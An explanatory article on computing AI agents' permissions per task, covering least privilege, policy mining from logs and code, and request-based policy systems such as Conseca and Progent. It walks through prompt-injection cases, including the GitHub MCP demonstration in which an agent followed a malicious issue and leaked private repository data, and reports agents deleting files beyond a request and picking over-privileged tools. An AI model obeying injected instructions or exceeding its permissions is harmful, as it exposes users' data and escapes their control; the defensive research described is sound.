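# Deriving an AI agent's permissions from its declared plan

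## What it means to derive permissions from a plan

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in an order it chooses. A tool may read a file, search a mailbox, run a command or propose a change to a program's code. Many agents find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A permission allows one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading the files of one code repository. An agent's grant is the set of permissions it receives for a task, along with any conditions on them. To use its permissions on a protected service, the agent also needs a credential, which is a token or key.

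Whoever installs an agent usually sets its permissions once, before knowing what tasks it will get. This works well enough for an ordinary program, because its developer wrote down every call it can make. Zhou and Zhang explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent's user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations, revising its choice as it learns more. Fixed permissions broad enough for every task the agent might get are far too broad for most of them, while permissions limited to the most common task prevent the agent from completing the others.

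The alternative is to compute a new grant for each task from a description of the work, such as the user's request or the agent's declared plan. The agent writes this plan before acting, listing the steps and tools it intends to use. A policy generator, usually also a language model, turns the request or plan into a policy.

### Least privilege, and who enforces it

The aim, known as the principle of least privilege, is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. They also warned that protection systems become much more complex once access rights have to change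 while programs run, at the request of those programs. Per-task permissions for agents require such changes.

Organisations rarely achieve least privilege even without agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a Microsoft analysis which found that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could issue a person with new permissions for every task. An agent's task, however, arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for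 an agent's capabilities to fit its current task and change as the task does, with explicit authorisation for anything more. None of these sources shows that software can work out the right permissions.

A policy also needs an enforcer, a component outside the agent that checks each action against the policy and blocks what the policy does not allow. Saltzer and Schroeder call the underlying requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) places the enforcer in a gateway between the agent and the application. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of an attachment, and the attachment contains an instruction to ignore everything before it and export all records. The model may well follow this instruction and propose the export. The gateway blocks the export because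 the policy for this request allows only reading and summarising.

The attachment in that example carries a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads to redirect what it does. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* also quotes the centre as saying it is very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate the problem. If so, it matters a great deal which permissions the agent holds when an injection succeeds.

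An enforcer helps only to the extent that its policy is correct. If the policy in the attachment example had allowed exports, the gateway would have let the export through.

### One GitHub token, two tasks and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through the site's own MCP server. The user gives the assistant a classic personal access token, an older kind of GitHub credential, and asks it to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

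Classic tokens are broad because they express permissions as scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines as named groups of permissions. The `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. In the server documentation that GitHub (2026) published in June, the tools for listing issues, reading issues and opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) all require `repo`. A user who wants the assistant to read issues in a private repository with a classic token therefore has no smaller scope to pick. Since January the server has hidden tools that a classic token's scopes do not cover, as GitHub (2026) announced, but a user with a broad token still gets a broad set of tools, whatever the task.

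In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated what an attacker can do with the surplus. They set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pacman game. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and they filed a malicious issue on this one. In it, they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter. Simon Willison reproduces the text in a note also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Acting as the user, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new Anthropic model at the time, to look at the open issues.

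The agent listed the issues, reached the malicious one and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and put the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and a salary into a pull request on the public repository. The victim was a demonstration account, so this is evidence that such a leak can happen, but not of how often it does. Still, the conditions were ordinary, and every tool worked as designed. The client program, Claude Desktop, asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs say that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching.

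A grant that matched the task would have blocked two steps of this attack. Without access to other repositories, the agent would have had no private data to leak, and without a write tool it could not have opened the pull request. Parkinson and colleagues likewise conclude that a newer, fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. Invariant Labs recommend a looser rule, enforced by their own product, that an agent may access only one repository per session. This also stops the leak, but an agent assigned to read issues could still edit the repository they belong to.

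Then the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build. The assistant now has to read the build log, find the fault and write code, but the fine-grained token that stopped the attack does not permit this. The server's default tools fit neither job well. They include tools for creating issues and opening pull requests, which the summary does not need, and leave out the group containing the log-reading tool that the repair needs.

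A user could make a new token for every task. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes the form for doing this, which takes an expiry date, a list of repositories and a level of access for each permission. One person can hold at most 50 such tokens, and they cannot yet do everything a classic token can, such as contribute to a public project the user is not a member of. For automated use, Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App can issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. GitHub therefore already supports narrow, short-lived credentials, but it has no way to decide which repositories and permissions each task needs.

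### The problem stated formally

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives definitions that make this decision precise. A task $T$ is a set of operations, namely those it takes to get the job done. A grant $F$ is a set of permissions or scopes. For each scope $s$ in the grant, let $M(s)$ be the operations that the service allows to a holder of $s$. The footprint of the grant is everything its members allow between them:

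$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

The grant is sufficient for the task when $T \subseteq A(F)$, that is, when the footprint contains every operation the task needs. A grant can go wrong in two ways. An under-grant is a permission the task needs but does not get, and it leaves operations in $T \setminus A(F)$. An over-grant is a permission the task gets but does not need, and it adds operations to $A(F) \setminus T$.

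For the issue summary, $T$ has two members, listing this repository's issues and reading one of them. The classic token is sufficient but has a large surplus. The user in a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues has 50 repositories, so counting each of the 40 tools once per repository gives a footprint of roughly 2,000 operations, when only two are required. The true figure will differ because some tools act on the account rather than on a repository. The fine-grained read token has almost no surplus for the summary, but it is insufficient for the build repair because its footprint doesn't include the write operations.

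The result depends on how finely one describes an operation. If "read an issue" were a single operation regardless of repository, a grant covering all 50 repositories would appear to give no excess access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a designer can apply least privilege, including which tools the model can see, the arguments of each call (the recipient, the file path, the amount), and how much of the output goes back to the model. A finer description exposes more over-grants, but it also gives the policy generator more details to get wrong.

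Granting everything avoids under-grants and granting nothing avoids over-grants, but avoiding both is difficult. An under-grant is noticed quickly because it stops the agent. An over-grant does not affect normal work, so it can remain for years until an attacker exploits it or someone misuses it by mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that design errors in general follow this pattern, with wrongful refusals coming to light quickly while wrongly open access may go unnoticed. An administrator who adjusts grants in response to complaints will therefore tend to widen them.

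Footprint covers only published permissions, but authority ultimately matters more, meaning everything a holder can cause to happen with its permissions and credentials. Parkinson and colleagues point to credentials stored inside tools and tokens kept by tool servers, which can each give an agent more authority than any record of its grants would suggest.

More seriously, nobody knows $T$ when the grant has to be made. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Both methods achieve the same goal but use different operations, so $T$ depends on how the task is done as well as on the task itself. The agent may also discover halfway through that it needs a file no one had anticipated. A policy generator therefore has to choose $F$ from a description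 of the work, before execution shows whether the choice was good. Xu also found that some tasks have no single smallest sufficient grant.

### Three things called intent

Papers on this subject often propose that permissions should follow "intent", which can mean what the user wants, what the user wrote, or what the agent says it will do, depending on the paper.

Zhu and Wang work from the user's request as stated, which they call expressed intent, because what the user wants is an "unobservable mental state". They distinguish expressed intent from inferred intent, which is the software's interpretation of the request, and from authorised intent, which is the part of that interpretation that existing policy permits.

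A user's request can differ widely from what they want, even when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy up a directory of five files: two project files, two pieces of rubbish, and an old backup containing credentials. Only the rubbish should be deleted. Three of four widely used coding agents also deleted the backup. The user had never written "keep the credentials", and permission to delete files in that directory would have seemed a fair reading of the request. Asking users to be more explicit would not fully solve this, because, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, a user cannot specify in advance every permission an agent may need.

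The declared plan is what the agent says it will do. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, use "task intent" in roughly this sense, for what the agent wants to do and how. Permissions are easier to derive from a plan than from the user's request, because the plan already names the steps and tools that a generator would otherwise have to guess. But the agent may plan more than the user asked for. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, tested cases where the planning model added work of its own. The user's task finished in 16 of 30 runs when a reviewer could only accept or refuse whole commands, and in 27 of 30 when a separate trusted model compared the plan with the user's words and wrote the tool calls itself.

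Agents also tend to choose tools with more privilege than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that they often did so in its tests, and even more often after a temporary tool failure. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 models chose such tools in over 30% of 544 scenarios. If a plan includes such a tool, permissions derived faithfully from it would be enough for the plan but more than the task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) addresses this by defining over-privilege to include any action that the task does not require or that the user's prompt does not authorise.

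### Five positions

Researchers and vendors disagree about which evidence should determine the grant, and how far to trust it. Their answers fall into five positions, which a single system may combine:

- Derive permissions from past use, by policy mining: infer the access policy from logs, existing permissions or program code.
- Derive them from the user's request, so that nothing the agent later reads can widen the grant.
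- Derive them from the agent's own plan, by computing a grant that covers the steps and tools it has declared.
- Grant them briefly on request (just-in-time access), so that the agent starts with little and asks for more when a step requires it.
- Keep to limits that people set in advance, with a ceiling that no derived grant may exceed, however convincing the request or plan behind it.

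## Deriving permissions from past use: policy mining

Security teams applied policy mining to employees and ordinary software long before they had agents to restrict. The first argument for it is that people are bad at writing permissions themselves. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined cloud applications whose developers had written their own permission lists. One application held 126 permissions for Amazon's image-recognition service, which its code never called. In another, 517 of 570 permissions belonged to a software deployment tool that the running application didn't need.

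A log records what an agent actually did, so a policy mined from it doesn't depend on such guesses. If an agent has prepared the same weekly report fifty times, the log lists every file it opened and every tool it called, including easily overlooked ones such as a currency table. Text that an attacker hides in today's email also can't change what the agent did last month, whereas it could affect a new request or plan. Because a mined policy exists before the task begins, an administrator has time to read and correct it.

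### From a log to a policy

Miners write policies in whatever form the organisation already uses. In role-based access control, a role is a bundle of permissions, and users get permissions by holding roles. Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues (2019), in *The Next 700 Policy Miners*, express a policy with at most $N$ roles as a formula:

$$\varphi(u,p) = \bigvee_{i \leq N} \big( UA(u, r_i) \wedge PA(r_i, p) \big)$$

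Here $UA(u, r_i)$ means that user $u$ holds role $r_i$, and $PA(r_i, p)$ means that the role includes permission $p$. A user therefore gets a permission if at least one of their roles includes it. The miner starts from a table of which users have, or have used, which permissions, and fills in $UA$ and $PA$ so that the formula reproduces the table as closely as possible. If thirty nurses have all opened the same twelve kinds of record, one role with twelve permissions replaces 360 separate entries. Early miners were designed to find the fewest roles, and later ones were also designed to match the roles to what the organisation knew about its users, such as their departments.

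Attribute-based access control uses rules about the properties of users and resources. A rule that lecturers may read the gradebook of any course they teach also covers lecturers the university has yet to hire. Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, give what they believe is the first algorithm for mining such rules from logs. It works roughly as follows:

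1. Reduce the log to a set of triples, each naming a user, a resource and an operation, and note how often each triple occurs. The algorithm ignores the order of events.
2. Pick a triple that no rule covers yet, and find the relations that hold between its user and its resource, such as belonging to the same department.
3. Write two narrow rules around it. One covers similar users who performed the same operation on that resource, and the other covers everything this user did to it.
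4. Widen each rule by replacing particular values with relations, so that "computer science staff may open computer science gradebooks" becomes "staff may open their own department's gradebooks".
5. Repeat until the rules cover every triple, then merge and simplify the rules and keep the best.

What counts as best depends on a score. For a policy $\pi$ and a log $L$, Xu and Stoller use

$$Q(\pi, L) = \mathrm{WSC}(\pi) + w_o \frac{|[\![\pi]\!] \setminus UP(L)|}{|U|} + w_u \, |UP(L) \setminus [\![\pi]\!]|_L$$

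and a lower score is better. The first term measures the size of the rules by counting their elements. In the second, $[\![\pi]\!]$ is everything the policy permits, $UP(L)$ is the set of triples in the log, and $|U|$ is the number of users, so this term penalises permissions that the log never showed. The third penalises leaving out permissions that the log did show, each in proportion to its share of the log entries. The weights $w_o$ and $w_u$ are for the administrator to choose.

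### Five log entries

A small invented case shows the trade-off. Three coding agents work on two repositories. Agents A and B belong to the web team, and agent C belongs to the billing team. The log has five entries: A read the web repository, A wrote to it, B read it, C read the billing repository, and C wrote to it. With every element of a rule counting as one, three candidate policies score like this:

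| Policy | Permissions granted | Not in the log | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent may read and write in its own team's repository | 6 | 1 | 3 | $3 + w_o/3$ |
| Every agent may read and write in every repository | 12 | 7 | 2 | $2 + 7w_o/3$ |
| Each agent may read its own team's repository, and A and C may also write there | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If $w_o$ is below 0.5, the miner selects the rule that opens every repository to every agent, because that rule is the shortest. Above 9, it selects a policy that copies the log exactly. In between, it selects the own-team rule.

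If the company does let each agent read and write in its own team's repository, the own-team rule is correct. It gives B permission to write, which is missing from the log only because B had not needed to write anything yet. Opening every repository would add six permissions across team boundaries, all of them over-grants.

Now suppose the web team installed B only to review code, and B should never write. The log would contain the same five entries, and the miner would produce the same rule, which would now be wrong. No value of $w_o$ can separate the two cases, because they have identical logs. Xu and Stoller describe a log as giving only a lower bound on what users are entitled to do, so any useful miner has to grant permissions that the log doesn't show. In their example, a lecturer adds and reads scores in a gradebook, while a teaching assistant only adds a score. The algorithm generates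 a rule that lets anyone teaching a course do both. This happens to match the original policy, which the researchers had written themselves.

Xu and Stoller raise the weight $w_o$ as the log becomes more complete, because a permission missing from a more complete log is more likely to be one that was not granted. Outside an experiment nobody knows how complete the log is, but a rough guess seems to be enough. When a log was 80% complete, guesses between 70% and 90% changed the accuracy of the mined policies by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

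### How accurate the miners are

Xu and Stoller tested their algorithm by generating artificial logs from known policies and checking whether it could recover those policies. Four of the policies were handwritten, for a university, a health service, a project management system and a video site. From complete logs, the algorithm recovered all four exactly. They then deleted entries until only 60% of the permissions appeared in the log. The mined policies averaged 0.95 for overlap with the originals, compared with 0.6 for a policy that merely copied the log. Fewer than 3% of the permissions in the mined policies were absent from the originals.

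These are good results under favourable conditions. The original policies were in the same rule language that the miner uses, so there was always a compact set of rules to find. The artificial logs also covered the rules quite evenly. In the larger tests, the most frequently used rule was only 25 times as likely to produce an entry as the least used, whereas a real system may read a file thousands of times for each backup it restores. Xu and Stoller wrote that they were eager to test the method on real logs once they could obtain some.

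Cotrini and colleagues did use real data, including access logs from Amazon. Unicorn is their method for building a miner for almost any policy language. The designer supplies a logical template, like the role formula above, and a function that scores how well a policy fits the data. Unicorn turns the score into a probability for each possible policy and searches for the most probable one. An exact search would take exponential time, so Unicorn uses a simpler distribution that approximates the real one.

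The Unicorn paper also says that a mined policy should generalise beyond past requests. If most students at a university have requested and received access to a computer room, the policy should admit all students, including those who never asked. A common check is to hide part of the data, mine a policy from the rest, and see whether it decides the hidden requests correctly. Cotrini and colleagues found that their miners came within 5% of the best specialised ones at granting legitimate requests. For the more elaborate policy languages, which had no miners before, the policies granted more than 75% of legitimate requests in every test and more than 80% in most. The false positive rate, the share of illegitimate requests that a policy allows, stayed below 5%.

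A policy that refuses a fifth of an agent's legitimate requests will interrupt many tasks, because a ten-step task needs all ten steps to be allowed. The false positive rate is a share of everything the agent should not do, which is usually a very large set. The GitHub assistant described earlier needed two operations out of roughly 2,000, so a 5% false positive rate would grant it about 100 surplus operations, or 50 for each operation the task needs. Xu and Stoller's 3% is a share of what the policy grants, which makes it a stricter measure.

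### What cloud providers offer

The large cloud providers offer simpler versions of the same idea. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer can generate a policy template from up to 90 days of entries in CloudTrail, the log of calls to Amazon's cloud services. The template lists the actions in the log, but the administrator has to fill in many of the resources. According to Amazon's documentation, the generator does not identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading one file in a storage bucket, so the administrator would have to add permissions by hand for an agent that mostly reads files. Google's IAM recommender compares the permissions in a role with those its holder has used, usually over the past 90 days, and proposes a role with fewer permissions.

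Comparisons of this kind produce figures such as the one in the Microsoft analysis cited earlier, which found that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. However, an unused permission may still be needed. A permission to restore a database from backup may go unused for years and still be the most important one the holder has. Cotrini and colleagues therefore suggest that administrators inspect the permissions that a mined policy leaves out and decide whether users need them.

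Yeboah-Duako and Datta object that auditing tools like Amazon's and Google's find excess permissions only after someone has granted them. An agent has to run for weeks with broad permissions to produce the log from which software can derive narrower ones, and an attacker may exploit the broad permissions during that time.

Microsoft released a preview of Dynamic Permissions, a product for agents, in its identity service Entra in November. Abdo (2026) had set out the company's plans in October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, summarises the intended design. An agent starts with no authority, or the least it can work with, and receives permissions for an approved task for as long as that task lasts. Nair (2026), in *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent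 Access*, adds that permissions can shrink or disappear when the task changes or ends. This design derives permissions from the task, so it is not policy mining, although the product's name and marketing might suggest that it learns from behaviour.

The part Bradley could test is closer to mining. It searches supported business applications for excessive permissions, lists the identities that hold them, and has a switch for correcting those permissions. His account does not explain how the software identifies excessive permissions. It could compare permissions with past use, with the agent's job, or with a fixed list of dangerous roles, and these methods would give quite different results for an agent that had just started a new kind of work. Many resource types in his test were unsupported or returned "Unable to check", and he expects almost nobody to adopt the product in its current state.

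In November, Microsoft (2026) also announced AI recommendations that suggest the least-privileged role for "the task at hand". The recommendations are for human users who activate a role, and they too start from the task.

### Mining the code instead of the log

Program code includes branches that have not run yet and so do not appear in a log, such as the one that handles a failed payment. Yeboah-Duako and Datta built PrivLess, a tool that infers permissions from code, and used it to measure how far real applications depart from least privilege. They studied 1,293 functions from 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short functions on demand.

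PrivLess finds where each function starts and follows its calls through the rest of the code, noting every request to an Amazon service. It looks up the permission each request requires in a table. The researchers compiled this table from Amazon's software and documentation, combining six partial sources with a weighted vote, because no cloud provider publishes a complete one. PrivLess also tries to identify which storage bucket or database table each request concerns. It then compares the result with the permissions the developers wrote, discards any they never granted, and restores some that the code may use indirectly, such as permission to write to a log.

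Developers had granted the applications 538,390 permissions in total, and PrivLess classified 1,896 as required. On average, each application had 683 permissions granted and 2.4 required. The gap between the medians is much smaller, with 9 granted and 1 required. Overall, 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed.

Wildcards explain most of the difference between the averages and the medians. A wildcard is a pattern that stands for many permissions, such as every action on a storage service. The 184 applications with a wildcard among their permitted actions averaged 2,878 permissions each, against about 15 for the other 605. They account for roughly 98% of the total. The headline figure therefore mainly reflects the breadth of wildcards, while the typical developer grants closer to nine permissions where one would do.

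One application in the study shows a simple form of this ordinary error. It manages a list of tasks with five functions, and a single policy gives all five the same six database permissions, though each needs only one. The function that displays the list can therefore also delete entries, which would matter if an attacker took control of it. Almost 89% of the applications used one policy for all their functions. Applications with a separate policy for each function averaged 23 permissions, compared with 739 for those with a single shared policy. Giving an agent one fixed set of permissions for many jobs is like giving all of an application's functions one shared policy.

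The figure of 1,896 is an inference and is probably a little low, because PrivLess misses calls that go through some third-party libraries and calls that bypass Amazon's software kit. To check whether applications still worked with the reduced permissions, Yeboah-Duako and Datta took five of them and ran each function under both policies. On a local imitation of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. On AWS itself, 21 of 31 did, but deployment problems affected many of those tests, and the researchers attribute only one failure to a permission that PrivLess had wrongly removed. Five applications are weak evidence that the reductions are right in the other 784, though even an error of several hundred permissions would barely change the overall gap.

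For agents, code analysis can reveal which permissions a tool requires, and a tool server could use this to avoid requesting more than it needs. But the model chooses which tools to use while it works, so there is no call graph to follow from the task to the permissions.

### What a log gets wrong

The most obvious problem is rare actions. A 90-day log will usually miss an annual tax filing or a recovery from a crashed server, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta similarly criticize log-based methods for missing code paths that nothing has triggered. Even when a rare action appears in the log, the scoring can favor leaving out its permission. In Xu and Stoller's formula, leaving out a permission that accounts for one entry in 10,000 adds a penalty of only $w_u / 10{,}000$ to the score. If keeping the permission requires a rule of size 3, adding that rule lowers the total score only when $w_u$ is above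 30,000.

Their basic algorithm avoids this by covering every logged permission. That is safe only if every logged action was legitimate, so they also describe a filter for logs that may contain misuse. The filter removes low-scoring rules, preferably using a score that takes frequency into account, and reports as suspicious the permissions that only those rules covered. An analyst then has to decide whether each one is an error or a false alarm. The filter may be unable to distinguish the emergency repair from the intruder's single visit, and it would treat an action that an intruder repeats every day as normal employee activity.

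Agents make this worse because an agent's log attributes every action to the agent, even when someone else prompted it. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the calls that the malicious issue prompted all used the user's valid token and succeeded. A miner that treated this log as a record of legitimate work would add the attack's actions to the assistant's normal permissions. Even without an attacker, agents tend to choose over-privileged tools, so a policy mined from their logs would include the excess privileges. Past behaviour is good evidence of need only if the agent used no more privilege than its tasks required.

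Deriving policies from logs also encourages the use of wildcards. If a function has read three images in one folder, a policy that lists only those files would block it from reading a fourth, so PrivLess itself replaces them with a pattern that covers the folder. This is reasonable when the folder contains only similar images, but if someone later stores scanned passports there, the pattern covers those too. Of the 789 applications, 630 had a wildcard in the resources they named, and 354 of these allowed access to any resource.

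Once an enforcer blocks every call outside a mined policy, the log of successful calls contains only calls the policy already allows. New needs appear only as refused calls, and someone has to decide which of these the policy should allow.

SELinux, a security system for Linux, has long had a tool for deriving permissions from past use, called audit2allow. SELinux attaches labels to programs and files, and its policy determines what programs with a given label may do to files with a given label. When SELinux refuses an operation, it logs the refusal. audit2allow reads these log entries and generates rules that would have allowed the refused operations. An administrator whose web server will not start can run audit2allow, install the rules, and have a working server in a minute.

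The rules audit2allow generates can be much broader than the problem requires. Suppose an administrator moves a web page out of a home directory and it keeps the label for private user files, so SELinux refuses to let the web server read it. The right repair is to relabel that one page. Instead, audit2allow would generate a rule that lets the web server read every file with that label, including everyone's private files, unless another protection stops it. If the refusal had stopped an attack, the tool would generate a rule permitting the attack, since a log entry does not record whether the refusal was a mistake. The tool's manual page warns administrators to check that the operations they allow are safe, and advises that changing the labels or the structure of the policy is often better than blindly accepting the broad changes the tool may recommend.

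People would face the same temptation with an agent that stops ten times a day to report a missing permission. They would be less likely to check each rule, because each refusal would concern a different task.

### When the next task is new

Most work on policy mining assumes that users have fairly stable jobs. A nurse's activity in March, for example, is a good guide to the permissions the nurse will need in April. But a general-purpose agent may summarise issues in the morning and repair a build in the afternoon, and its log mixes the two tasks.

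In the notation introduced earlier, suppose that an agent has completed tasks $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ and a miner derives one grant $F$ that covers the whole log. Its footprint then satisfies

$$T_1 \cup \cdots \cup T_n \subseteq A(F)$$

The grant includes every past operation, even those the next task $T$ does not need, and this surplus grows as the agent's work becomes more varied. The grant is also insufficient if $T$ requires something the agent has never done and the miner has not generalised that far. More history does not remove the surplus. If the GitHub assistant's log included build repairs, the grant would include write access, and the assistant would still have that access the next time it read a malicious issue.

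An obvious improvement is to mine each kind of task separately. Xu and Stoller describe earlier work by Gal-Oz and colleagues that used logs of which permissions people exercised together in a single high-level operation. The method turned each such set into a role, then removed roles that few users had or that seldom occurred. An agent's log could support a similar method if it recorded which task each call belonged to, with one mined grant for summarising issues, for example, and another for repairing builds.

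Policy mining would suit an agent that does the same few jobs on a schedule, where the log is long and the next run resembles the last. It could also help with varied work, by showing administrators which permissions no task has used. But when a new task arrives, someone or something still has to decide which earlier tasks, if any, it resembles. The log has no entries for a task that hasn't started, so that decision has to be based on what the user has asked for.

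## Deriving permissions from the user's request

An agent may act in a user's mailbox or bank account only because the user asked for something, so the request is the natural place to look for limits on what the agent may do. A request to summarise the inbox authorises the agent to read messages but not to make payments, even if it still holds a bank credential from an earlier job.

The request also arrives before the agent has opened any email, web page or GitHub issue, so an attacker who writes one has had no chance to influence the agent. If software sets the permissions from the request at that moment and lets nothing else change them, a malicious message can't widen them later. Such a policy would have stopped the leak in the Invariant Labs demonstration. It would also have worked the first time the user gave the agent this task, when a mined policy would have had no log to draw on.

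### Choosing a file as a grant of access

Desktop software offers an older version of this idea. A text editor can normally open every file its user can, although the user picks only one in the "Open" dialog. *Announce* (2005), a post on a GNOME mailing list, introduced a replacement dialog called a powerbox. It looks like the ordinary dialog, but when the user picks a file, the powerbox also grants the program the right to open that file, so the program needs no access to the rest. Another GNOME mailing list post, *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, explains that the dialog must be a separate, trusted component. Only the user can enter a filename into it, so the system can distinguish the user's requests from the program's.

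*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this to cameras, location, contacts and other resources. The operating system supplies buttons that applications can embed, and clicking the camera button gives that application permission to take a picture. To stop a malicious application from sliding a button under the user's finger, the system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. The design was meant to replace permission lists that users accept at installation, which give permanent access, and pop-up prompts, which users learn to ignore because most of them concern things the users already meant to allow.

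A click identifies one file and one operation, so the system has nothing to interpret. But a request such as "refund the person who sent me money last week" names neither the person nor the amount, so a policy generator has to infer which permissions the request requires and can get them wrong.

### Writing a policy for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed using a language model for this translation. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, the documentation of the available tools, and trusted context, which is information the developer believes an attacker can't control. The model writes a policy for that one task. For each operation, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the policy without using a model. If the code refuses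 an action, it returns the stated reason to the agent.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email. It allows sending email if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent".

This is far narrower than access to the whole mailbox, but it has gaps. As printed, the recipient rule accepts any address containing "@work.com", which would include eve@work.com.example.org. The reason generated for this rule is that recipients must be on a list of Alice's colleagues, but the rule doesn't check that list. A hijacked agent could also put "urgent" in the subject line itself. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reasons match the rules. A developer can also ask the user to approve a policy before the agent starts.

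The developer also has to decide which context to trust. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses, email categories, and the names of files and directories. More context helps the model write tighter rules, such as limiting recipients to one team instead of the whole company, but it also gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address is long enough to contain an instruction.

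The researchers tested Conseca on 20 office tasks on a Linux machine, such as backing up important files by email, and repeated the set five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. With a fixed policy that blocked all changes, it completed none. The researchers also planted an email telling the reader to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when its task was only to categorise emails. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is very little evidence about security, but it shows that Conseca can allow or refuse the same action depending on the user's request.

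Conseca has trouble with a request like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The policy generator can't read the email, because email is untrusted, so it can't determine which tools the tasks will need. The policy also checks each action separately, so a rule that permits sending one harmless email also permits sending a thousand, which together may do harm.

### Updating the policy during the run

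*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The agent now needs three more tools, which nobody could have worked out from the user's request.

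A Progent policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to one tool under conditions on its arguments. The enforcer applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. After each call, updating the policy takes up to three steps:

1. A model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the request and the call, but not the result of the call.
2. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result as well and proposes a new policy.
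3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the new policy with the old one.

Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. The solver checks whether the proposed policy $P'$ satisfies

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If an update only removes permissions, it is a narrowing, and Progent applies it immediately. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Either a person decides, or a setting accepts or rejects expansions automatically. In the example, adding the three tools is an expansion. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is alice, restricting messages to alice is a narrowing. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this causes the updating model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver will still classify the change as an expansion.

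Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. However, the remaining calls can still be the wrong ones. In the example, the approved expansion lets the agent message anyone on Slack. If an attacker got the updating model to treat eve as the user's Slack name, restricting messages to eve would count as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without approval.

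Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains prompt injections. With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both the agent and the policy generator used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

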